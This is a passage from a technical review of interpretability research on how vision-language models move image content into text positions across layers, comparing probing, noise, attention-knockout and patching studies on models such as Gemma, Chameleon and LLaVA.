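Ogata and Nakashima also used CKA to compare how each model and DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without text, represent the same photographs. The first layers of Gemma 4 12B, EVE and Fuyu best matched layers 0 to 2 of DINOv2, and their deeper layers matched later DINOv2 layers. In contrast, layer 0 of Qwen3-VL best matched layer 19 of DINOv2, with a CKA of 0.74. For audio, they compared Gemma with the Audio Spectrogram Transformer. CKA rose from 0.00 at layer 0 to 0.89 at layers 4 and 5, then fell to 0.23 by layer 48. The concept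 probe's accuracy rose and fell in much the same way.

Two networks can have a high CKA just because both group photographs by concept, but that wouldn't explain why the early layers of one match the early layers of the other. A second test supports the idea that Gemma's early layers process low-level detail. Ogata and Nakashima removed the high spatial frequencies from 60 photographs, which blurs edges and textures, and compared the hidden states before and after. The change, measured as one minus CKA, was 0.52 at layer 1 and 0.27 at layer 48.

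The models in these comparisons differ in size, training data and much else. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained two families of models on the same data at 11 matching sizes, from 1.1 to 44 billion parameters. One family had a SigLIP 2 encoder and the other received projected patches. Without an encoder, image tokens moved away from their input states in much earlier layers, while text tokens changed almost identically in both families. This is probably the best evidence that early layers take over the encoder's work, although the families also differed in their attention masks. Only the encoder-free models let the patches of an image attend to one another in both directions.

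Encoder-free models take time to develop this ability. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the models' loss on multimodal data fell slowly at first, then sharply. In an 8-billion-parameter model, attention to image tokens at layer 12 rose from 0.217 before the sharp drop to 0.645 after it. Chen and colleagues suggest the loss falls slowly at first because it covers only text. Image tokens therefore receive a training signal only when text positions attend to them, which happens very little until the image tokens carry useful information.

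*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) describes encoder-free models that are still in this slow phase. One such model's loss on document images fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens. But replacing the document with a uniform image never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all of the improvement came from modeling the text. Fully trained public models such as Gemma 4 12B do use the image, and the paper reports 0.53 to 0.76 nats of layout information in three of them.

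### When the answer stops depending on the image positions

Concept probes can't show when the model uses what the image positions contain. To find out, Ogata and Nakashima added strong random noise to every image position after a chosen layer, then ran the remaining layers. They repeated this for each layer. The task was to say whether the subject of a photograph was alive, and always giving the more common answer would score 64.5% on the 124 photographs they used.

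In Gemma 4 12B, noise at the image positions after any layer up to layer 20 reduced accuracy to that level or below. Accuracy was about 94% with noise after layer 23 and at least 95% with noise after layer 24. The image positions therefore stopped mattering soon after the concept probe peaked at layer 21. With audio, the change came at a similar depth, but noise had a much weaker effect.

In Chameleon, the change came earlier. Accuracy was 64.5% with noise after any layer up to layer 7, then rose to 68.5%, 75.0%, 80.6% and 91.1% with noise after layers 8, 9, 10 and 11. Accuracy without noise was 87.1%, slightly lower than with noise after layer 11, a difference of five photographs.

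This test can show when information transfer ends but not when it starts. Suppose information about the photograph moves steadily into the text positions from layer 5 to layer 22. Noise in the image positions after layer 15 doesn't erase what has already been transferred, but later attention heads copy that noise into the text positions. Accuracy could therefore collapse even though much of the transfer had already happened. Attention knockout avoids this problem because it cuts the connection between image and text positions instead of introducing noise.

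Ogata and Nakashima found the same boundary in Gemma when they varied the strength of the noise by a factor of four. This is weaker evidence for the boundary than it seems, because transformer layers normalize hidden states before using them. Once the noise has overwhelmed the image, stronger noise makes little further difference.

In Chameleon, the image information might not even have reached the question tokens by layer 11. Serra and colleagues found that it reaches the text mainly through the marker at the end of the image. The noise covered only the 1,024 image tokens, not this marker, so accuracy would recover as soon as the marker held the information. The question was also easy, and a model might need the image positions for longer when it has to count objects or read small print.

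### Whether images and text vary along the same directions

Ogata and Nakashima also looked for alignment, using the same photographs and a written description of each. At every layer, they subtracted the mean from each modality's hidden states and found the 20 directions of greatest variance. The overlap is the average singular value of $U_I^\top U_T$, where the columns of $U_I$ and $U_T$ are these directions for images and text. It is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if they are orthogonal. Random 20-dimensional subspaces of Gemma's hidden space have an average overlap of 0.061.

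In Gemma 4 12B, the overlap between images and text was 0.06 at layer 0, no better than chance. It rose to 0.53 at layer 19, where the text directions captured 34% of the variation among images, and then fell. Audio's overlap averaged only 0.15 with images and 0.14 with text.

Chameleon's image-text overlap rose from 0.059 to a peak of 0.091 in layer 4, then fell to 0.047 at layer 11, where accuracy in the noise test had recovered. Image information had therefore left the image positions even though the two modalities never shared many directions. In Gemma, the overlap peaks just before the image positions stop mattering, so alignment may help with transfer there. Ogata and Nakashima did not test this, which would require preventing the alignment and checking whether the answers get worse.

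Like CKA, the overlap is unaffected by any constant offset between image and text representations, so a probe can identify modality perfectly even when the overlap is high. A high overlap also doesn't show that matching concepts point the same way, because images and text could encode yellow in opposite directions along the same line.

### Image tokens that resemble text from deeper layers

In encoder-based models, image tokens may enter the language model already more processed than word tokens. *LatentLens* tested this by running nearly three million short captions through each language model and storing the words' hidden states at eight layers. It then found the five stored states most similar to each image token.

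Image tokens at layer 0 mostly matched the hidden states of words at middle layers, a pattern the paper calls the mid-layer leap. When OLMo-7B received images from a SigLIP encoder, most of the matches came from layer 8, and with Qwen2-7B most came from layer 16. By those layers, a word's hidden state reflects the sentence around it.

The matches were usually meaningful. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five matching words described the patch or something related to the picture. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers tested, this was true of 68% of image tokens. Comparing the same tokens with the vectors in the model's input vocabulary gave only 32%, and the logit lens gave 24%. Lee and colleagues compared image tokens with words out of context, which may help explain why they found the tokens at the input of GLM-5.2 barely closer to word vectors than random vectors were.

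A single linear layer worked about as well as a three-layer network, so the resemblance doesn't require a complicated adapter. It depends on the training task, though. When the adapter was trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" to questions about an object's location, the share of tokens with meaningful matches fell by 34 percentage points.

Image tokens also changed less than words in the models with a frozen language model. Their cosine similarity to their layer-0 states often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for words it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. The image tokens' vectors were often 10 to 100 times as long as those of words, which exaggerates this difference. In Qwen2-VL, whose language model was also trained on images, the similarity for image tokens fell from 0.96 to 0.10.

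A November 2026 update to *LatentLens* reports that in three public models, the same few stored words were the nearest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each dimension fixed this and produced more meaningful matches. These words could also distort which layer the matches come from, so the mid-layer leap in those models needs checking with the rescaling applied.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen language model, Gemma-2-2b, through a linear adapter. They then used sparse autoencoders, one per layer, that other researchers had trained on the text-only model. A large reconstruction error means the autoencoder's language features describe a hidden state poorly.

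For image tokens, both the error and the number of active features fell with depth and settled around layer 18 of 26. The descriptions of the strongest features also began to match the image's contents at about that depth. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are misaligned with language features in the earlier layers.

Both findings could be right, because Venhoff and colleagues compared image tokens only with language features from the same layer. An image token that resembles text from layer 10 would fit layer 2's features poorly, just as the layer-10 text itself would. Applying the layer-10 autoencoder to image tokens at layer 0 would test this explanation. A constant offset between the modalities could also increase the error, since the autoencoders were trained only on text.

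Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, reduced the effect of such an offset by subtracting a separate baseline from each modality. In Gemma 3 4B, they took the hidden state for a word such as "Jupiter" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Starting from a gray image, they adjusted the pixels until the image's hidden state, minus that of plain gray, pointed in the same direction as the word's difference from its average. If GPT-5 could identify Jupiter in the resulting picture, the directions for the word and the image corresponded.

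At layer 1, GPT-5 could identify the optimized pictures for more than half of the animals tested, 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. GPT-5 was given the category in advance, which makes guessing easy when there are only four seasons. Without that hint, only animals were reliably recognizable. Alignment could still be higher than these results suggest, because the optimization may have missed suitable pictures. Some image and text content therefore seems to align in the first layer, where a modality probe's accuracy would almost certainly still be near 100%.

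### Patching and replacing tokens in PaliGemma

Shanbhag and colleagues use this head start to explain when vision-language models combine images with text. In their account, which they call "process then retrieve", image tokens enter with finished content but text tokens still need processing, so the model processes text in its early and middle layers and retrieves visual information near the end. Their main evidence is the experiment that copied hidden states from early layers into the last three. They repeated it in two other models and measured the change in output probabilities as KL divergence, where 0 means no change.

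| Model | Early image states in last layers | Early text states in last layers |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.01 | 11.36 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.28 | 40.89 |

The samples were small: most experiments used 100 to 200 images, and patching in PaliGemma2-10B used 82. The standard prompt was always a question about how many objects were in the image. The low values for image states may also mean only that text positions have already copied the needed information.

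Another result from PaliGemma2-10B supports this explanation. Copying text states from layers 18–22 into the last four of the model's 42 layers lowered the score for the correct answer only from 12.84 to 12.63. The text positions therefore already held most of what the model needed for its answer about halfway through the network. This suggests that text does not need the full length of the network, although the paper says it does. The result is also hard to reconcile with the model retrieving visual information only near the end.

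The attention measurements are also weaker evidence for late retrieval than they seem. In PaliGemma-3B, the last token's average attention weight was about 0.005 for each text token. The average for each image token stayed below 0.001 until it peaked at 0.0013 in layer 16. But the paper describes an input with 1,024 image tokens, and even at 0.0005 each, these would together receive about half of all attention. The peak can't be correct for that many tokens, because their weights would add up to more than 1, which is the total for all tokens.

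In a separate experiment on 100 images, Shanbhag and colleagues chose eight caption words per image, found the image token most similar to each word at layer 0, and replaced that token with the word's vector. Attention to those positions increased in early, middle and late layers. They argue that because the meaning stayed the same, the model must have been responding to the change of modality. They also argue that words attract more attention because they need more processing.

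The replacement may have changed the meaning. In the models that Hua and colleagues tested, image and caption tokens had almost no similarity at layer 0, so even the image token closest to the word might have little to do with it. The replacement also changed the length of the vector and put a word among patches. Inserting random words, or patches from another photograph, would help show which of these changes attracted the attention.

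They also switched off the attention heads that attended most to the image, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. The method section lists 5, 20 and 50 heads, while the results describe captions after removing 5, 10 and 50 but give accuracy for 5, 10 and 20. With 5, 10 and 20 heads removed, reported captioning accuracy fell from 83% to 81%, 78% and 66%, respectively. Accuracy on questions started at 68% and was 72%, 72% and 68% after the same removals. Removing 20 heads therefore made captions worse but had no net effect on question accuracy.

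### What reaches the last token

Probing a text position for image content detects transfer more directly. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, trained probes to identify a dog's breed from the last token of the prompt. The prompt asked only whether the image showed an animal, so the text gave no clue to the breed. In LLaVA-1.5, accuracy began to rise slightly in the first two layers. Some image information therefore reaches the last position in those layers, although the model may not use it.

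Yu and Lee then tested the same probes on reworded questions. In LLaVA-1.5, changing "show" to "feature" made little difference in layers 1–4 but reduced accuracy by about 40% at layer 13, and accuracy recovered in later layers. When the question asked about a plane instead of an animal, which changes the answer to no, accuracy stayed low in the later layers. When the question asked for "1 or 0" instead of "yes or no", accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then fell.

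Yu and Lee infer four stages: processing the image (layers 1–4), combining it with the wording of the question (5–11), reasoning about the answer (12–15) and formatting it (16 onward). LLaVA-Next followed a similar pattern. In Qwen2-VL, the first stage lasted only one layer and reasoning continued until about layer 20. Yu and Lee attribute these differences to Qwen2-VL's language model, but the model also differs from the LLaVA models in its image processing and training data.

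A drop in accuracy after rewording doesn't prove that the model is combining image and text. Suppose the hidden state at the last token is $b + q$, where $b$ encodes the breed and $q$ encodes the wording. During training $q$ is constant, so the probe's thresholds adjust to it. With a new wording $q'$, the score for breed $k$ changes by

$$w_k\cdot(q' - q),$$

where $w_k$ is the probe's weight vector for that breed. The shift can make the probe choose the wrong breed even though $b$ is unchanged and the two parts never interact. Training the probe on several wordings, or refitting only its thresholds, would help distinguish a shift like this from real mixing. Without such a control, the results mainly indicate when the wording starts to affect the last token.

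de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, found that early layers can reorganize image content even when an encoder has already made it easy to decode. They gave Ministral 3 (3B), an encoder-based model, nine images with made-up class labels and asked it to label a tenth. The model was right 82.4% of the time. Its image tokens separated the classes about as well at the input as at layer 15, so a content probe would suggest that nothing much had happened in between. Over those layers, however, the effective number of dimensions that carried the class information fell from 32 to about 10. The reduction depended partly on attention between the images.

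This compressed information then moved to the text tokens around layer 16. A classifier that compared the full hidden states of those text tokens did little better than guessing, but it reached about 90% accuracy when it compared them after a learned projection onto a small subspace. When de Senneville and colleagues removed 15 directions of this subspace from the hidden states, the model's accuracy fell by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points when they removed 128 random directions. Image content at a text position can therefore affect the answer even when ordinary similarity measures barely detect it.

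### Two reasons for early separation

Image tokens can differ from text tokens in early layers because the model hasn't yet identified what the image shows, as in Gemma 4 12B. They can also differ because an encoder has already identified what the image shows, while the text tokens don't yet incorporate their context, as in Qwen3-VL. A modality probe would probably reach nearly 100% accuracy in both models, and also in the undertrained models from *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, which make little use of document images.

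When image tokens are still close to raw pixels, a text position that attends to them early might receive the information that part of the picture is yellow, but not that the yellow part is a shirt. Fusion that depends on recognizing objects can't happen until the model has processed the image further. With an encoder, the objects are already identifiable at layer 0, so any delay in fusion must have another cause. For example, the text positions may not yet represent the question well enough to attend to the right patches.

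Both situations may occur in a single layer. In Gemma 4 12B, the audio probe is already at its peak at layer 6, while the image probe peaks 15 layers later. A modality probe at layer 6 could separate audio from text and images from text equally well, even though the audio is much closer to being fully processed than the images.

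## Blocking the flow between image and text to locate fusion

To find the layers where image content moves into the text, researchers cut the connection between image and text in some layers and check whether the model's answers get worse. These experiments test whether the model relies on the information that a probe detects in its hidden states.

### What each intervention removes

Attention knockout stops some positions in a transformer from attending to others, in this case text positions from attending to image positions. Mor Geva and colleagues used it in 2023 to trace facts through text-only models. The attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ is proportional to $e^{s_{ij}}$, where the score $s_{ij}$ compares the two positions, so setting $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ makes the weight zero.

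Setting $s_{ij}$ to $-\infty$ for every text position $i$ and image position $j$ makes the corresponding attention weights zero. Text positions can still attend to text, and image positions to images.

After knockout, the attention weights for each position must still add up to one, so the remaining weights grow. If a text position gave the image a total weight of $p$, knockout multiplies its other weights by $1/(1-p)$, which is a factor of ten when $p=0.9$. A model could therefore get worse because it lost image content or because its other attention weights grew.

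Layer skipping also removes the processing of the image tokens. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) applies knockout over a range of layers and copies each image token's hidden state from the start of the range to the end. Because skipping includes knockout, any damage beyond that of knockout alone must come from the lost processing at the image positions.

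*Where Does Vision Meet Language?* uses layerwise masking, which sets the image tokens' features to zero at a chosen layer. The paper doesn't make clear whether the zeros persist in later layers. If they do, the method tests whether the model still needs the image positions from that layer on, much like the noise test by Ogata and Nakashima. If the original features return in the next layer, it tests only the chosen layer. Setting features to zero also doesn't hide a position from attention. In a model without bias terms, a zero vector gets an attention score of 0, which the softmax counts as $e^0=1$, so 576 blank patches can still take up a large share of the attention while contributing nothing to the output.

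The choice of layers matters as much as the method. When researchers block the flow from image to text in only the first few layers, later layers can still use the image and make up for the loss. Unchanged accuracy then means that the model can do without transfer in the early layers, although some transfer may normally happen there.

### The most damaging layers in three models

Palacios and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, which is newer than the LLaVA-OneVision model that Serra and colleagues studied. They used 2,000 questions from each of six benchmarks and rescaled the scores so that 1 is the unmodified model's score and 0 is its score with the image removed from every layer.

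Skipping the image tokens in the first six layers left average performance above 90% in all three models. Performance fell to chance only when the skipped range reached about halfway through the network. Skipping five layers at a time had little effect at either end of the network and did the most damage in between.

| Model | Most damaging five-layer window | Layer where the last token best reflects the image's class |
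|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Around layer 8 | 12 |
| InternVL2-8B | Around layer 12 | 16 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | Around layer 16 | 20 |

The last column comes from a separate test without any intervention, in which the models classified photographs by choosing among ten lettered options, with the letters shuffled for each photograph. At each layer, Palacios and colleagues counted how many nearest neighbors of the last token's hidden state came from photographs of the same class. In all three models, this count peaked about four layers after the most damaging window. This fits a sequence in which image content first moves into the text positions and the last position then gathers it.

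Comparing attention knockout with layer skipping revealed a stage of purely visual processing in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Blocking attention from text to image between layers 6 and 12 had no effect, but making the image tokens skip those layers greatly reduced performance. The model therefore has to process the image tokens in those layers, even though the text tokens don't yet have to attend to them.

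In LLaVA-1.5, knockout and skipping did similar damage at similar depths. Palacios and colleagues infer that image processing and transfer happen at the same time. It could also be, more simply, that early processing makes LLaVA-1.5's image tokens no more useful than they were when they left the adapter. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 has a different encoder and language model and trained on far more image-text pairs, so it's hard to know why the two models differ.

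With text-only inputs, by contrast, skipping just a few early layers reduced performance on language tasks almost to guessing. Palacios and colleagues suggest that early layers assemble words from word pieces, a step image tokens don't need. This agrees with the finding in *LatentLens* that image tokens resemble word representations from middle layers. The comparison with image tokens isn't entirely fair, though, because skipping a layer for a text-only input also removes that layer's processing at the position that produces the answer, while skipping it only for image tokens leaves that processing intact.

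The pattern extends to Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, which takes in images through separate cross-attention layers. The model kept all of its average performance (103.5% of the original) with only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 switched on, but just 39.5% with only the other cross-attention layers on. This result doesn't depend on the position of image tokens, because the model's text sequence contains none.

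### Attention without content

Knockout in the first few layers does reduce accuracy somewhat, and some researchers took this as a sign of early fusion. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, show that the change in attention weights causes most of the loss. They invented a gentler intervention, attention merging, which keeps the total weight on the image but moves all of it to one randomly chosen patch $k$:

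$$\sum_{v} A_{iv}\,W_V h_v \quad\longrightarrow\quad \Big(\sum_{v} A_{iv}\Big) W_V h_k.$$

The text positions keep the same attention weights on one another but can no longer attend to 575 of the 576 image patches. The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Without intervention, accuracy is 61.95%.

| Layers | Knockout | Merging |
|---|---|---|
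| 1–2 | 57.41% | 61.98% |
| 1–7 | 57.18% | 61.51% |
| Middle layers | 51.73% | 49.42% |

In the first seven layers, removing nearly all of the image had almost no effect on performance, as long as something still received the attention. In the middle layers, merging hurt performance even more than knockout, so one patch is clearly not enough where the model depends on image content. This answers the objection that a single patch might summarize the whole picture because CLIP has already mixed information across patches.

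Most of the damage from early knockout came from layer 1. Blocking all image tokens there lowered the average score over four benchmarks and two LLaVA models from 72.6 to 65.2. Blocking them in layers 2–7, where the fixed system prompt could absorb the attention instead, lowered it only to 72.1. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the first layer's value vectors (the vectors $W_V h_j$ that attention adds up), which are very different for image and text tokens.

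Suppose each patch vector is $m + c_v$, where $m$ is common to all patches and $c_v$ is particular to one. Merging removes nearly all of $c_v$ but keeps $m$ at full strength, while knockout removes both. If merging is harmless but knockout is not, the text positions may need only $m$ in layer 1, which identifies the input as an image but not what the image shows.

Fan and colleagues conclude that image and text have no meaningful exchange in the shallow layers. In support of this, blocking the 10% of patches that received the most attention left GQA accuracy at 62.0% in layers 1–2 but reduced it to 54.09% in layers 9–15. Blocking the least attended 10% in those middle layers had almost no effect. Still, Yu and Lee could predict a dog's breed slightly better from the last token after only two layers of the same model. A little content seems to cross early, but the model's accuracy doesn't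 depend on it arriving then.

Knockout can also do much more damage than removing the image. When Serra and colleagues blocked all attention from text to image tokens in LLaVA-OneVision, its score on VQAv2, another question-answering benchmark, fell from 0.80 to 0.00. A model that only lacked the image should score higher, because many of the questions have a likely answer. The models tested by Palacios and colleagues scored between 0.39 and 0.43 on VQAv2 with no image in the prompt. The score of zero therefore suggests that knockout disrupted LLaVA-OneVision's ability to answer at all. Pixtral and VILA-U scored 0.37 and 0.39 under knockout, close to what would be expected without the image.

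### Why studies disagree about the layer

*Where Does Vision Meet Language?* covered seven models and six question-answering datasets. Zeroing the image tokens sharply reduced accuracy at several layers, nearly all within the first twenty, and had little effect after that. But in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Next, InstructBLIP and ViP-LLaVA, accuracy dropped again at a late layer, such as layer 29. The paper calls this a review layer, where the model supposedly uses the image once more before answering. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL had no such layer.

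The case for a review layer is weak. If the zeros persist through later layers, zeroing at layer 22 also removes the image from layer 29, so it should do at least as much harm as zeroing at layer 29. If they last for only one layer, the drop at layer 29 could come from a review layer, but results from Fan and colleagues make that doubtful. When they discarded every image token from layer 26 onward in LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on GQA, which both studies used, fell only from 61.95% to 61.91%. The zeros may disrupt attention at layer 29 without removing anything the model needs.

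The same paper reports that when Qwen2.5-VL had to answer from an intermediate layer, its accuracy was near zero before layer 18. This measure places fusion too late, because a model can combine image and question before its output layer can decode the answer. Palacios and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the answer from the last token several layers before the model's own output layer could.

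Tasks make a difference too. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, applied knockout in nine-layer windows to LLaVA-1.5-13B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The models read text in photographs, wrote captions and reasoned step by step about charts. To compare answers of different lengths, they multiplied the probabilities of an answer's $L$ tokens and took the $L$th root. They then calculated the percentage change from the original probability $p$ to the probability $\hat p$ after knockout:

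$$\Delta = \frac{\hat p^{\,1/L} - p^{\,1/L}}{p^{\,1/L}} \times 100.$$

Without the root, a 5% drop in the probability of every token would make a 125-token answer look 99.8% less likely. The root corrects for answer length, but it can hide a large loss in one word. If the probability of one crucial token falls by 99% and the other 124 are unaffected, $\Delta$ is only about −3.6%. Saporita and colleagues also analyzed individual words, which helps detect such losses.

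In these blocking experiments, fusion happened mostly in early to middle layers, though the pattern varied by model and task. Captioning and text reading depended on direct access to the image while the model wrote its answer. In chart reasoning, the image contributed throughout the written steps, and the final answer relied mainly on those steps. Words for spatial or temporal relations depended strongly on the image, while articles and pronouns did not.

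Long answers make it harder to say that fusion finishes at a particular layer, because the model runs all its layers again for each new word. Fan and colleagues tested this by processing the prompt normally, then removing the stored image information from layers 9–15 while the model wrote its answer. The score on MM-Vet, a benchmark with longer answers, fell from 31.2 to 28.3, but GQA accuracy barely changed (62.0% to 61.8%). GQA answers are usually a single word, which the model has already computed by the end of the prompt.

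Even within one model, the layer where fusion begins can vary from question to question. In *KVE-KD*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) defined it for Qwen3-VL-8B as the first layer where a single image token noticeably affects the last position of the prompt. They subtracted one image token's contribution from that position's attention output, then calculated the cosine similarity between the original output and the result. They counted the effect as noticeable if removing some image token brought the cosine below 0.99, a change in direction of about 8 degrees.

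On five benchmarks, the average onset was between layers 7.3 and 8.0. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, the average was 9.35, and the onset for some questions was as late as layer 26. The onset was at layer 9 for a question about whether a picture showed three giraffes, and at layer 20 for one about a player's jersey number.

When the researchers instead defined the fusion layer as the one with the largest change, its average rose from 7.34 to 10.07 on GQA and from 9.35 to 17.76 on TextVQA. The model and the questions were the same, so these shifts came only from the change in definition.

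The first definition can also miss transfer. If 300 patches contribute equally and together make up half of the output, removing one barely changes the output. Because the method examines only the last position, it can't detect image content that first moves into the words of the question. The search starts at a preset layer, which the paper doesn't specify, so the narrow spread on the other five benchmarks may partly reflect the starting point.

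| Study | Evidence used to locate fusion | Model | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palacios and colleagues | Largest drop when five layers skip the image | LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | Around layers 8, 12 and 16 |
| Fan and colleagues | Drop in accuracy that merging doesn't prevent | LLaVA-1.5 | From about layer 9 |
| *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* | Drop after zeroing image tokens | Seven models | Several of the first 20 layers |
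| Saporita and colleagues | Less probable answer after nine-layer knockout | Three models | Early to middle, depending on task |
| Zhang and colleagues, *KVE-KD* | First noticeable effect of one image token | Qwen3-VL-8B | Layers 7–9 on average |
| Zhang and colleagues, *KVE-KD* | Largest effect of one image token | Qwen3-VL-8B | Layers 9–18 on average |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the model and the question stay the same. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with short answers, the most damaging window is around layer 8, and knockout starts to substantially hurt performance at about layer 9. Discarding the image from layer 20 onward still lowers the GQA score by 2.8 points, while discarding it from layer 26 has almost no effect. Transfer in this model therefore runs through much of the middle of the network, and each study has identified a different part of it.

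### Information measures without an intervention

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tracked information about the answer through the layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. At each layer they averaged the image tokens into one vector $X_V$ and the question tokens into another, $X_L$, then divided the information that the two provide about a target $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S.$$

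$R$ is redundant information, available from either vector. $U_V$ is available only from the image vector, and $U_L$ only from the question vector. $S$, the synergy, is available only from both vectors together. For example, suppose a shirt is yellow or blue with equal probability, and the question asks whether it is one of these colors, chosen at random. Neither the photograph nor the question alone predicts whether the answer is "yes," but together they determine it. The synergy is one bit and the other parts are zero.

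On six types of GQA question, vision-unique information peaked at layers 0–1 and then declined. Language-unique information rose sharply from about layer 19 and made up about 82% of the total in the last layer. Synergy is below 2% according to the abstract, but between 2.5% and 11% in the paper's final-layer figures, depending on the type of question.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into language instead of fusing the two. The difference is smaller than their labels suggest, because "language-unique" describes where the information is, and a text position can hold content that came from the photograph. In the shirt example, once the model has computed the answer "yes" at the text positions, the question vector predicts the answer by itself, so the bit of synergy has become a bit of language-unique information. Successful fusion should therefore produce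 low synergy and high language-unique information in the last layer.

The low synergy in early layers is harder to interpret because the estimates treat the variables as jointly Gaussian and depend only on their covariances. For example, if we code the shirt's color as $v=\pm1$, the color in the question as $q=\pm1$, and the answer as $vq$, then the answer has zero covariance with both $v$ and $q$. The method could therefore miss the synergy altogether.

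The absolute numbers are also implausibly high if $Y$ is the answer itself. The total averaged 22 bits in the last layer, which would require more than four million possible answers. The appendix instead defines $Y$ as the model's score for the correct answer, which avoids this limit but changes what the analysis measures. Wu and colleagues recommend caution about the absolute values and trust the general trends more.

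The decomposition alone can suggest where information about the answer is located, but not whether the model uses it or how it got there. A knockout experiment in LLaVA-1.6-7B therefore blocked attention from the question to the image in all 32 layers. If the late language-unique information comes from the image, blocking this attention should reduce it. It fell slightly in three of the six tasks but rose in the other three, contrary to this prediction. The largest increases were 7.7% on questions about relations and 9.5% on one type of question about attributes.

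When the image comes before the question, the causal mask prevents this knockout from changing any image token. The information that the image vector carries about a fixed target, $R+U_V$, should therefore stay the same, but on relation questions it rose from 0.87 to 1.00 bits. Either the target changed along with the model's scores or the estimate is noisy, and either explanation makes the knockout results difficult to use as evidence of transfer.

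### Separate clusters, one working connection

Chameleon and Emu3 can describe images even though their image and text tokens never share a cluster. Serra and colleagues used attention measurements, knockout and patching to find out how content passes from image tokens to text tokens.

They first measured how text positions divide their attention between the image tokens and the end-of-image token that follows them, using 10,000 prompts, each containing a photograph and the words "This animal is a". In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40–50% of this attention between layers 2 and 6, and more than 15–20% in the second half of the network. In Emu3, which the researchers had fine-tuned to both generate and describe images, its share was above 30–40% after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, its share was 10–20% up to layer 13 and less than 10% after that.

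High attention doesn't prove that a token carries content. In Chameleon, the last image token received an even larger share of attention in the middle and final layers, between 66% and 86%. But its hidden states barely reflected which animal the photograph showed, while the end-of-image token's hidden states did reflect it.

Serra and colleagues then blocked the text's attention either to just the end-of-image token or to all the image tokens, leaving the end-of-image token available in the second case. VQAv2 measures question answering, and the COCO and Flickr30k scores measure how closely captions match human ones. The ImageNet score is the share of nearest neighbors at the output that belong to the same animal class.

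| Model | Blocked | VQAv2 | COCO | Flickr30k | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | All image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | Nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | All image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
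| | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| | All image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In Chameleon, blocking the single end-of-image token reduced performance on every task more than blocking all 1,024 image tokens did. Blocking it also removed nearly all of the larger Chameleon-34B's captioning ability, but had little effect on LLaVA-OneVision.

Serra and colleagues call the end-of-image token a narrow gate, but some image content reaches the text without passing through it. Blocking the image tokens lowered Chameleon's scores on three of the four tasks. In Emu3, blocking the image tokens lowered the VQAv2 score more than blocking the end-of-image token did, although the paper's text describes the end-of-image token as more important in both models. Answering questions about details may require direct access to the image tokens, while captioning can rely on a summary.

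Ordinary knockout can miss the gate. Blocking attention from text to image tokens left Chameleon's ImageNet score unchanged because the content reaches the text in two steps, first from the image tokens to the marker and then from the marker to the text. A knockout experiment therefore has to include any marker that could carry content, or its results may wrongly suggest that the model doesn't need the photograph.

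Knockout can disrupt a model in other ways, so activation patching provides stronger evidence. Serra and colleagues chose ten pairs of animals, such as a bald eagle and a barn spider, with 100 photographs of each animal. They ran the model on a photograph of one animal and, at one layer, replaced only the end-of-image token's hidden state with the state from a photograph of the other. The replacement is a normal hidden state for that position, so it shouldn't disturb attention the way a missing token does.

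At the best layers, Chameleon favored the second animal's name over the first in about 90% of cases, and Emu3 did so in about 75%. Chameleon's answer usually matched the spider, even though its image tokens still came from the eagle. The same replacement had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

Patching began to work about 30% of the way through the network, around layer 10 of 32 in Chameleon-7B. Before that, the marker presumably keeps collecting information from the original photograph, which overwrites the replacement. This agrees with the noise test by Ogata and Nakashima, in which Chameleon stopped depending on its image positions between layers 8 and 11.

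These results show that image content can reach the text while the two modalities remain separable. Chameleon can use a photograph even though its modalities are separate in every layer, including the last. Image content must reach the text even if fusion takes place at the end-of-image token, which might be said to belong to neither modality, because the answer comes from a text position. Text positions stay separate from image positions after receiving that content.

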